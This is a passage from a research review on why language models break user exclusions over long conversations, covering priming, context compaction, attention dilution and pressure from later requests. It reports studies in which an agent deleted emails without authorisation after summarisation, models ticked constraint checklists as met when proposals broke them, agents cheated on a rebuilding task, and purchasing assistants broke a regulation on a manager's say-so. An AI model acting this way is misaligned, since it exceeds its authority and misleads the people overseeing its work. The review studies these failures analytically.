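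In Chen and colleagues' edit-catalog experiment, by contrast, listing the failed edits and forbidding them made repeats much rarer. The list named the failed edits again, so priming alone should have made repeats more common. Chen and colleagues used models with tens of billions of parameters, while the two models that received Gumaan's instruction had at most half a billion. Chen and colleagues also listed the edits they banned, while Gumaan gave a general rule, and the model had to find the relevant calls in the history.

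None of Gumaan's models had more than 1.7 billion parameters, so the 83% share may not hold for the models behind current chatbots. Within each family, the larger model showed a weaker effect, mainly because it copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan therefore advises against using the line as a prediction.

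Copying also does not explain why the model first chose the failed call. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 tasks by itself, always choosing the most likely token. When failures stayed in the context as usual, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failure, this rose to 80%. Deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake, so the model made it again. Removing a rejected suggestion from a conversation could have the same result if that suggestion was the model's default answer.

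### Reliance on earlier replies

Larger models also carry over material from their own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 answered 729 user messages from 150 real conversations. A judge model found that 104 of the answers (14.3%) had wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. The most common problem was "intent override", in which the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. In one example, a user who had received code for a method called UMAP wrote "use t-SNE instead". The new code used t-SNE but kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug.

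To test whether conversation length caused the problem, the researchers took the 96 answers in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new answers. None of the new answers showed the problem, so length alone was not enough to produce it. The test shows little else, because replacing the earlier replies also removed any material the model could have carried over from them. The researchers also did not regenerate the answers with the original replies in place, so some of the problems might have disappeared by chance.

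*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) examined attention in agents that play games, search the web and navigate mazes. As the history grew, the models paid more attention to their own earlier replies, especially to the tokens at the same position in those replies as the token they were writing. Attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The pattern resembles copying from a template, but the measurements do not show that it causes repetition.

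Wan and colleagues cleared all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 54.4 to 68.9 and that of GPT-4o mini from 64.6 to 71.1. Unlike Gumaan's agents, theirs chose tokens partly at random, so they could act differently in a context they had seen before. Trimming removes old observations along with the agents' own words, and it shortens the text, so the gains don't measure the effect of removing those words alone.

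An assistant may also return to a rejected option because it misunderstood an earlier message. In an example from *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records the opposite. When the user rejects a 4 p.m. flight, the assistant learns that this flight is wrong but not why, so it may then propose one at 3 p.m. It has again offered something the user ruled out, but because of the misunderstanding rather than priming.

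### When to name the excluded option

Banning an option by name is most useful when the model would probably have chosen it anyway. In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, listing the forbidden words made far more descriptions follow the rules, so the ban easily outweighed any priming. A traveller who dislikes jazz should name it when asking for a plan for New Orleans.

Naming an excluded option is riskier when the model was unlikely to suggest it anyway, because the ban has little to prevent and the name may introduce the option. In the revised version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana found that the ban had raised the excluded word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This was the typical failure for words with low "semantic pressure", meaning those the model was unlikely to produce without the ban. Failures with these words were rare, and they almost have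 to involve a rise, since an unlikely word can become the model's answer only if its probability goes up. Saying "no jazz" when asking for help with a trip to Reykjavik might therefore do more harm than good, but probably not often.

Copying is more of a problem with small models and with long exact strings. When an agent keeps repeating a failed command, describing the failure is safer than quoting the command, as long as the description still makes clear what to avoid. In a chat, the user cannot easily remove the assistant's earlier suggestions, so they can still influence the model after a clear rejection, whether or not the rejection names them again.

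One of Rana's untested alternatives to "Do not say Paris" is a ban on the whole category, such as "Do not mention any cities". This avoids the name but also rules out Lyon and Marseille. Measuring the effect of the name itself would require giving a current model the same exclusion with and without the name, which none of these experiments did.

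## What happens to an exclusion as the conversation grows

Models often break an exclusion more as a conversation gets longer, but several things change at once. Suppose a traveller rules out jazz, chats about other matters for an hour, then asks for a weekend plan and gets a jazz club. The software may have dropped the exclusion from the context when it cut or summarised old messages. The exclusion may still be there but have less influence because of all the text that followed. The model may be able to use the exclusion but fail to connect it with the new request. Or the exclusion may be just as effective at each point in the plan, but a long plan has more points where jazz could appear.

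If a model has an independent 2% chance of bringing back an excluded option at each point where it could do so, the chance of at least one lapse is 18% in a reply with 10 such points and 64% in one with 50. A study that compares short early replies with long late ones could therefore show a steep rise in lapses even if the exclusion had not weakened.

| What went wrong | Can the model restate the exclusion? | What should help |
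|---|---|---|
| The exclusion is gone from the context | No | Stating it again |
| It has less influence | Usually | Stating it again near the request, or boosting attention to it |
| The model does not see that it applies | Yes | A general reminder to consider earlier preferences |
| The output offers more chances to slip | Yes | A shorter output |

### Exclusions lost in summaries

Software agents often produce more text than their context can hold. The surrounding software then usually asks a model to summarize the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. An exclusion given earlier in the conversation remains in the context only if the summary includes it.

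In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the AI assistant OpenClaw had deleted emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment prompted by the incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software summarized it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

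The agent deleted nothing before the summary in all 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the exclusion and 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary lost it, so losing the exclusion made deletions much more common. The exact rates are uncertain, because the 100 sessions combined only 20 random seeds with five different follow-up messages. The request to continue also came only after the summary, so it may have caused some of the deletions.

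When the user repeated the exclusion in the follow-up message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of the summaries, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. After a summary like that, a repeated exclusion conflicts with the task the agent is working from.

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 rules into long chats and agent histories, then tested several ways of shortening the chats and histories. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Some methods were crude, such as keeping only the last five turns, but written summaries also lost many rules. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the conditions. Most methods did worst on chats that the researchers had combined from an average of 128 separate conversations. A model summarizing such a chat might assume an early rule was out of date, even though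 the rules began with "For the rest of this session".

Retention also depended on how much text the summary had to cover. In one set of agent histories, the better methods kept about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the longer histories required fitting roughly ten times as much material into the same space.

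Summaries of real work are better at keeping instructions, but they lose exclusions more often than most other kinds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents, and found that the next summary kept 81% of the 269 instructions given before it. It lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The figure for exclusions rests on fewer than 96 cases, and a judge model decided what counted as lost. A second judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

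Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a record of what the user excluded, though perhaps not in the way the user wanted. An agent can also recover much of what it was building by rereading its own files, but an exclusion may exist only in the conversation.

In another task, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The agents were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, but GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

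The first summary in a run omitted 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would survive ten summaries only 35% of the time. But part of the rise may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models lost the most rules and probably account for most of the later summaries, since they went through 15 to 28 summaries per run when the software summarized early.

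Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well on their tasks whether the software summarized early or late, so an operator who only monitors task success would not notice that the rules had been lost. A lost rule does not always lead to a violation, however. In the program-rebuilding task, cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started.

### Preferences the model does not apply

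An exclusion can also fail while its text is still in the context. Zhao and colleagues tested this by placing unrelated exchanges from real chats between a user's stated preference and a question it applied to. They chose questions whose usual answer would violate the preference, as in the New Orleans example, so a model that ignored the preference would score close to zero.

Without further help, most of the models scored below 10% after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. The models date from 2024, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. But the text was far shorter than their maximum context, so truncation cannot explain the failures.

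The researchers then added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without repeating it. The table shows how often three of the stronger models followed preferences when recommending restaurants to travellers.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
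| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder could only help a model that could still find the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, could find it across about 103,000 tokens, so it failed without the reminder because it didn't apply the preference. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Pro after ten turns. After 300 turns, the reminder helped neither Gemini nor Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find or use the preference.

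Dilution also doesn't fit well with another result. When Zhao and colleagues scattered other preferences through the conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original one more often. In a separate test, it did so even when an earlier preference contradicted the original. If added text always weakened earlier instructions, these additions should not have helped. The researchers suggest that the additions drew the model's attention to preferences in general.

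Newer models still do worse in longer conversations. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, wrote histories for 100 fictional users and added random conversations to reach lengths of up to 247,000 tokens. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the user's preference, fit with that preference, and usefulness. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored significantly lower on all three measures at each increase in length from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no significant decline, possibly because it made little use of the preferences even in short conversations.

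At 142,000 tokens, the GPT-5 models scored lower when most of the random conversations came after the user's personal messages than when they were spread among those messages. The total length was the same, so the distance between the preference and the question must also matter.

A general reminder improved the GPT-5 models' answers at this length about as much as supplying the five most relevant passages from the history. At 247,000 tokens, the passages helped more than the reminder. This suggests that the models could usually find the preference at the shorter length if prompted to look for it, but had more difficulty at the longer one.

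In this length test, the models had to infer users' preferences from experiences the users described over several conversations. Guo and colleagues also combined dislikes with likes, so the decline may be larger or smaller for a plain exclusion such as "no jazz".

### Bullet points and incident numbers

The most detailed measurements of how well models follow rules over a long session come from Gamage, who ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model helped investigate a simulated computer failure. In the second turn, it read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

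The table gives results for Mistral Large 3. Each figure is based on 30 trials. In some trials, the software also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context, about 10,000 tokens in total.

| Turn of the report | No bullet points | No bullet points, tool descriptions added | Required incident number, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 100% |
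| 13 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Without the tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%. Gemma 4 31B never broke the ban without the descriptions, and broke it only twice in 185 trials with them. Nemotron 120B's compliance fell from 77% to 43% by turn 10 but recovered to 63% by turn 25. Gamage recorded results for individual rules for only four models, so the other eight provide no evidence about whether prohibitions and requirements behave differently.

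The difference between prohibitions and requirements was also less regular than the comparison of bullet points with incident numbers suggests. Without the tool descriptions, Mistral followed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" at least 87% of the time at every length. Its compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Qwen never followed the requirement to add a closing tag in more than 47% of its reports. Models often use bullet points in an incident report and have little need for "however", so how strongly a model tends to do something by default may explain the results better than whether a rule prohibits or requires it.

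Gamage attributes the decline to dilution. The policy appears only near the start of the session, and each later turn adds text that competes with it for attention. The study also discusses whether the models may be copying their own earlier replies. A reply that includes the incident number is an example for the next one, and so is a reply that has slipped into bullet points. The experiment could not separate the two explanations, because the models always saw their own earlier replies.

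Gamage argues that copying can't be the whole explanation because some models omitted required phrases early in the session. But without the tool descriptions, Nemotron followed the three requirements 37% to 57% of the time at turn 5 and 87% to 100% of the time at turn 25. Copying could produce this rise because each success makes the next more likely, whereas dilution should weaken old requirements.

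The added tool descriptions are a partial test of dilution. In Qwen, they reduced compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. In Mistral, they made a noticeable difference only at turn 5, where compliance fell from 22 of 30 reports to 15, a gap that could be due to chance. Replacing the descriptions with neutral text of similar length would show whether their length or their content was responsible. Gamage ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but nobody has run it on Mistral or Qwen. Neutral text accounted for 38% of the increase in rule-breaking in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the content of the descriptions mattered more than the amount of text in those two models.

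The reports may also have become longer, which would give the models more chances to break the ban on bullet points. A report on 16 turns of investigation may well have more to list than a report on five. If slips are independent and equally likely at each opportunity, 3.5 times as many opportunities are enough to reduce compliance from 73% to 33%, since 0.73^3.5 is about 0.33. Gamage did not control for report length, so the fall in compliance doesn't measure how much weaker the ban had become.

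### Dilution inside the model

Dilution has a simple mathematical basis. The attention a model pays to all earlier tokens adds up to 100%. If it were spread evenly, an instruction of *P* tokens followed by *t* further tokens would receive a share of

share = *P* / (*P* + *t*)

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token exclusion would get 10% of the attention in a 500-token conversation and 0.1% in a 50,000-token one. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, so they can keep attending to an important instruction, but as the text grows they have to weight it more and more heavily relative to the rest to give it the same share.

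*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two prompts, such as sentences that differed in one word, and followed both with the same text, so any difference between the model's internal states had to come from the prompts. After *t* tokens of this text, the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^(−*α*), where a larger *α* means the influence fades faster. In trained models, *α* was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in all but the first layers. At 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter.

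Information from the prompt can reach a new token in two ways. The model can attend to the prompt itself, or to later tokens that already contain information from it. In untrained networks, the second route preserved this information for a long time. Training weakened that route, so trained models lost the information faster than untrained ones.

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the text, to cancel their shrinking share. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, this reduced *α* from 0.56–0.98, depending on the layer, to 0.11–0.29. In the last layer, *α* fell from 0.65 to 0.25, but only to 0.53 when Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long passage just after the prompt. This is better evidence for dilution than a decline in compliance, because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly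 and included a comparison.

Large chatbots may not lose exclusions at this rate. The largest model measured had 1.5 billion parameters, the models had received only pretraining, and the prompts were mostly ordinary sentences rather than instructions. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost in proportion to 1/*t*, but the proof sets no useful limit for trained models at the lengths tested. Even a small internal difference can change the next word if two options are almost equally likely.

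A prompt can keep affecting a model's output through the text the model has already written. After 512 tokens of free writing, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the latest words with more than 80% accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. A model that starts in French continues in French because its earlier text is in French. The required incident number may have persisted in the same way. An exclusion often leaves no similar text for the model to continue from.

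### What attention measurements can show

Measuring the attention an exclusion receives may not show whether dilution has weakened it. Zhao and colleagues compared attention in Mistral 7B before and after they trained it to follow preferences. The trained model followed preferences more often, and its attention to the text containing them rose by up to 4.97%. But training changes many things in a model, so the extra attention may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. In Rana's test with one-word answers, attention to the ban was almost the same in failures and successes.

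Xiang found that attention is a poor measure of how much information a model takes from its prompt. Trained models direct much of their attention to the first token and to separators, even when these carry nothing specific to the prompt. Information that arrives through later tokens doesn't appear as attention to the prompt. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt correctly predicted the rate of forgetting only during a short early stage of training. The amount of attention an exclusion receives therefore doesn't show whether it still influences the answer.

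Changing how much attention a model gives its instructions is more informative than measuring that attention. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024, according to Xiang, that models drifted away from their standing instructions within a few rounds of dialogue, and they proposed a way to strengthen attention to those instructions. Xiang tested a similar boost on the instruction "answer only in French". It raised the share of long answers written entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

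The effect was less clear in eight-turn conversations in which the user wrote in English. The larger model stayed in French throughout in 78% of conversations without a boost and in 84% to 91% with one. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the largest gain was about four conversations and could be due to chance. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the text. Extra attention to an instruction may therefore help even when dilution is not the problem, so an improvement after a boost does not prove that dilution was the cause.

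Boosting also had side effects. A moderate boost made Pythia-160m slightly worse at predicting unrelated text, and stronger boosts made it worse still. In long single answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share that discussed the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang did not test exclusions, but boosting could be a particular problem for them because boosting a ban also boosts the name of the excluded option, which could strengthen priming.

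## Pressure from later requests, and the case for sycophancy

A model can bring back an excluded option even in a short conversation, with the exclusion still in its context, if the user later asks for something that favors that option. Sycophancy is one possible explanation, but only in a narrower sense than usual.

### What sycophancy would mean here

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model moves towards it, and the move sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction the user needed. Warmth alone doesn't count, and neither does changing position in response to new evidence. Most research on sycophancy looks at cases where the user says something false and the model agrees. An exclusion isn't a factual claim, so the nearest equivalent is a model that favours the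 user's latest request, or an answer that will impress the user now, over an exclusion the user stated earlier.

Sycophancy alone does not predict that a model will bring back an excluded option. Suggesting a jazz club will annoy a traveller who dislikes jazz, so leaving it out is also more likely to please them. Sycophancy predicts a lapse only if the model gives the latest message much more weight than earlier ones, or if the user is unlikely to notice. A user could easily miss a broken rule in a long research plan, but would be much less likely to miss a jazz club planned for Saturday night.

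Two other explanations predict the same output. The model may have interpreted the new request, perhaps reasonably, as replacing the exclusion. Or it may tend to give every user richer and more ambitious answers because such answers scored well in training. Confirming that the exclusion still holds should correct a misinterpretation, but may do little to change a general tendency to elaborate.

Tests of sycophancy about facts also need adapting before they can apply to exclusions. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five exchanges. Under the paper's rules, a model should not abandon a supported position because the user insists, is upset or claims seniority, but should revise it when the user supplies new evidence. The models tended either to yield or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. A user can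 lift their own exclusion by insisting, even though insisting cannot make a false claim true. If the traveller says "fine, include some jazz", the model should include it without asking for evidence.

### Research proposals under pressure

The most direct evidence about later requests comes from DriftBench, a test of whether models keep to a research brief while a user asks for improvements. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write proposals from 38 briefs in 24 fields. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief, on measles outbreaks in US counties, excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Its banned moves include adding a simulation of how the disease spreads and using social media posts to measure vaccine hesitancy.

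Each model worked on each brief under four conditions:

- **Single request:** the model writes the final proposal at once.
- **Neutral:** the model drafts a proposal, the user writes "Continue." four times, and then asks for the final version.
- **Pressure:** the user instead asks for something "more novel and more publishable", a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story.
- **Checkpointed pressure:** the requests are the same, but the model also has to reflect on the brief twice along the way.

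In all four conditions, the operator's instructions told the model to track the hard constraints and to refuse any refinement that would violate one.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the objective, the constraints and the banned moves. The answer never entered the original conversation, so it could not serve as a reminder. Average accuracy after the fifth turn was 97.3%, and every complete answer passed the 80% threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 81% because a length limit cut off many of its answers. With a higher limit, it scored 100%.

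The brief was still in the context, so this tests recall only in the sense that the model could find and restate the rules. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window, so truncation cannot explain the failures that followed.

Kruthof labels a run "knows but violates" if the model restates the brief correctly but a judge model finds that the final proposal stretches or breaks at least one hard constraint. The table gives the share of such runs.

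| Model | Neutral, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not judged | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

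Gemini 3.1 Pro's neutral figure may be slightly too low because of the cut-off answers. For the other five models with both figures from Opus, pressure made the rate about two to three times as high. The neutral conversations had the same number of turns, so the content of the requests must have mattered.

The rates differ between judges because GPT-5.4 scores proposals about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Most proposals scored 3 or 4, and anything below 4 counts as a failure, so a small difference in strictness changes many verdicts. The judges' scores are much closer on the effect of pressure, which lowered the average by 0.32 points with Opus as judge and 0.34 with GPT-5.4, compared with a single request.

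Much of the non-compliance was also unrelated to later requests. In scores that combine the two judges, 33% of proposals failed after a single request. The failure rate was 31% in neutral conversations and 53% under pressure, so the requests for improvement account for about 20 points.

Opus also scored every turn for two of the models. Flash-Lite's failure rate rose from 42% to 79% as soon as the user asked for something more novel and publishable, and reached 87% by the fifth turn. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%. Flash-Lite's immediate jump suggests pressure from that request more than gradual dilution. Making the models reflect on the brief lowered Qwen's failure rate from 55% to 36%, but Llama's only from 93% to 92%. In PrefEval, by contrast, a simple reminder had restored most of o1-preview's compliance.

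### Stretched limits and ticked boxes

A failed run in DriftBench usually involves a minor departure from the brief. In 91% of the "knows but violates" runs under pressure, Opus gave a score of 3, meaning the proposal stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously. On average, the models stretched or broke between 3% and 15% of a brief's constraints. The share of proposals that clearly broke a constraint rose from 0.6% after a single request to 4.3% under pressure in Opus's scoring, and from 3.6% to 26.6% in GPT-5.4's.

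Human readers found more serious problems than Opus did. Four raters assessed 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition produced them. They found a clear violation in 2 of 26 proposals written after a single request (8%) and in 15 of 41 written under pressure (37%). Of the 486 constraints that both the raters and a judge model checked, the raters marked 61 as stretched or broken and the judge marked 26. The raters varied widely in strictness, flagging between 15 and 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the rise under pressure is large.

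Models kept to plain prohibitions much better than the headline rates suggest. A language model sorted the 234 hard constraints into eight types, and prohibitions had the lowest failure rate. Judges found them stretched or broken in 2.5% of checks across all conditions and 3.6% under pressure. For limits on resources such as money, the figures were 19.8% and 25.7%, though there were only seven such limits. Adding a component nearly always raises the cost of a study, but it need not involve what a prohibition rules out. Some prohibitions may also have excluded things the model would never have proposed.

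DriftBench's adherence score leaves out the banned moves, which are the closest match to a user's exclusions. So although DriftBench is strong evidence that models can restate rules they are not following, it is weak evidence about how often they bring back options a user has excluded.

The operator's instructions also required every answer to end with a checklist of the constraints. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge had found a constraint stretched or broken. All came from five of the models under pressure, with or without checkpoints. The constraint appeared in the final checklist in 229 of these cases. The models marked it as met in 223 and as unmet in none. The final message openly proposed relaxing the constraint in only two of the 282 cases.

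These checklists were useless for checking compliance, because the models ticked the items whether or not the proposal complied. It is less clear that the models misreported their work, since some of the ticks may have been correct. Opus reviewed 50 of the proposals originally judged to be departures, without seeing those verdicts. It found a clear departure in only 6 and none in 19, and could not tell in the other 25.

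One run shows that later pressure isn't always responsible. Flash-Lite's first proposal for the measles brief set the minimum county population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. The model repeated the wrong figure in later checklists, gave the right one when asked to reproduce the brief after the fifth turn, and then marked the wrong one as met at the end. Sycophancy towards a later request cannot have caused the mistake, because it came before the user had asked for any improvement. The model may have repeated it by copying from its own earlier text.

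### Why differences between models do not settle the question

On identical prompts in DriftBench, models' failure rates ranged from 7.9% to 93.4%. Kruthof treats this range as evidence against sycophancy as the cause, on the grounds that sycophancy would make all models comply equally with the latest request. But models are not equally sycophantic. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer endorsed by the user in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, so one would expect large differences between models in DriftBench too if sycophancy caused the failures. Elsewhere, Kruthof is more cautious and leaves open whether the failures reflect sycophancy, a judgment about which instruction has priority, or an attempt to impress.

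Comparing the models' sycophancy scores with their DriftBench results would help only a little. Seven models are too few for a reliable correlation, and a more capable model might do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. An experiment that varies the role of the user's approval while keeping the model the same would be more informative.

Shapira and colleagues ran such an experiment with factual multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer. They added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. However, they followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party. The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The score depended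 only on correctness in both versions, and changing the audience made little difference.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. Their result does not rule out approval as the origin of the habit, because a model that learned to agree with users during training might keep agreeing when no user is watching. Uncertainty can also contribute. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) investigates this possibility for models that conform to a user's view. When a user has excluded an option, a model would have little reason to doubt what the user said, but might well be unsure whether the exclusion still applies.

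A similar experiment could test exclusions. The user would give a brief that bans a method and later make a request that this method would satisfy. The researchers would then change one feature at a time and count how often the model brings back the banned method.

| Change | If the cause is sycophancy | If the model takes the new request to replace the ban | If the model favours impressive answers |
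|---|---|---|---|
| A private grader sees the answer instead of the user | Fewer lapses | No change | No change |
| The user adds that the ban still holds | Fewer lapses | Almost no lapses | Little change |
| The user asks for a simpler plan, which the banned method would also provide | Little change | Little change | Fewer lapses |

The grader would have to apply the same criteria as the user; otherwise the first change would alter the criteria as well as the audience. The experiment would also need a version without any later request, to measure how often the model breaks the ban anyway, and another with neutral text of the same length in its place, to measure dilution. The first row might show no difference, as with factual questions, unless the habit depends on the user's presence.

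DriftBench provides some evidence against the idea that the models thought the new requests replaced the constraints. None of the requests asked for a constraint to be dropped, and a proposal can become more novel without exceeding its budget. The models were also told to refuse changes that would break a constraint. GPT-5.4 shows that a model could respond to the requests and still keep to the constraints, since its proposals became more complex under pressure while its average adherence score fell by only 0.01 points.

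Sycophancy is harder to separate from a preference for impressive answers. Proposals written under pressure contained an average of 14.6 methodological elements, such as analyses and controls, compared with 10.1 in neutral conversations. But the user had asked for improvements and an extra component, so a model that only followed these instructions would also have written longer and more elaborate proposals. Failures remained common when the user asked for more rigour instead of more novelty, occurring in 20 of 21 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4 of 22 with GPT-5.4. Elaborate proposals suit both kinds of request, so this follow-up does not separate the two explanations either.

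If sycophancy turns out to be a cause, reducing it may also make models less responsive to reliable information. Opus 5, which rarely followed the user, also followed credible sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues also disabled the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers in each of two small open models. This made the models less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable corrections. A model made more resistant to later requests might similarly keep to an exclusion after the user has lifted it, although Shapira and colleagues did not test exclusions.

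### Apologies that change nothing

A user who notices a lapse will probably object, and the model may apologise. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often apologised without changing their position. In the study, 14 models answered questions about subjects such as health, law and history, and a simulated user then challenged each answer with a remark like "That's completely false." Of the 32,340 replies, 33% contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim.

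Overall, the models validated the user in some way in 85% of replies and kept their claim unchanged in 65%. Models again differed greatly in how often they dropped their claim, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

Keeping the claim was often right, because the challenges came without evidence and many of the original answers were correct. If a user wrongly denies that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, the model is right to politely keep its answer. The same response would be a fault after an objection such as "I said no jazz", because the user is the authority on what they have excluded. The 59% therefore can't be used to estimate how often models apologise for a lapse and then repeat it, though it does show that an apology is poor evidence that the next answer will be different.

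### Rules that a manager waives

In companies, the person making a request may not be the person who set the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace. The operator's instructions described an environmental regulation that applied to purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while one without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

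When the instructions plainly required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models always chose one. The tests of pressure from managers used softer wording that reported the regulation without giving an order. When a manager also gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and level of fine. An urgent deadline reduced compliance even more. With the softer wording and a small, unlikely fine, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time.

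The softer wording makes these results less relevant to a clear exclusion such as "never use uncertified suppliers". The assistant was wrong to accept the manager's exception because a manager cannot waive a state regulation, but accepting it would have been correct if the manager had set the rule. Researchers testing for sycophancy therefore have to establish who may lift a rule before they count accepting an exception as sycophantic.

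Several results fit better with models weighing the rule against the money and the risk of a penalty than with models trying to please whoever was asking. Under the strict wording, mentioning a small fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, although nobody had made a new request. Under the softer wording, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. When the user asked the assistant to double-check its choice, compliant answers stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time for most models, while non-compliant ones often changed. A model that simply gave in when questioned would have changed both kinds of answer.

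In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the reply mentioned the regulation, so models also break rules they can state outside research proposals. In DriftBench, the final checklists concealed the departures, whereas the purchasing assistants' replies usually let a reader see that a rule existed and that the recommendation went against it, though some gave no reason for overriding it.

### When two instructions cannot both hold

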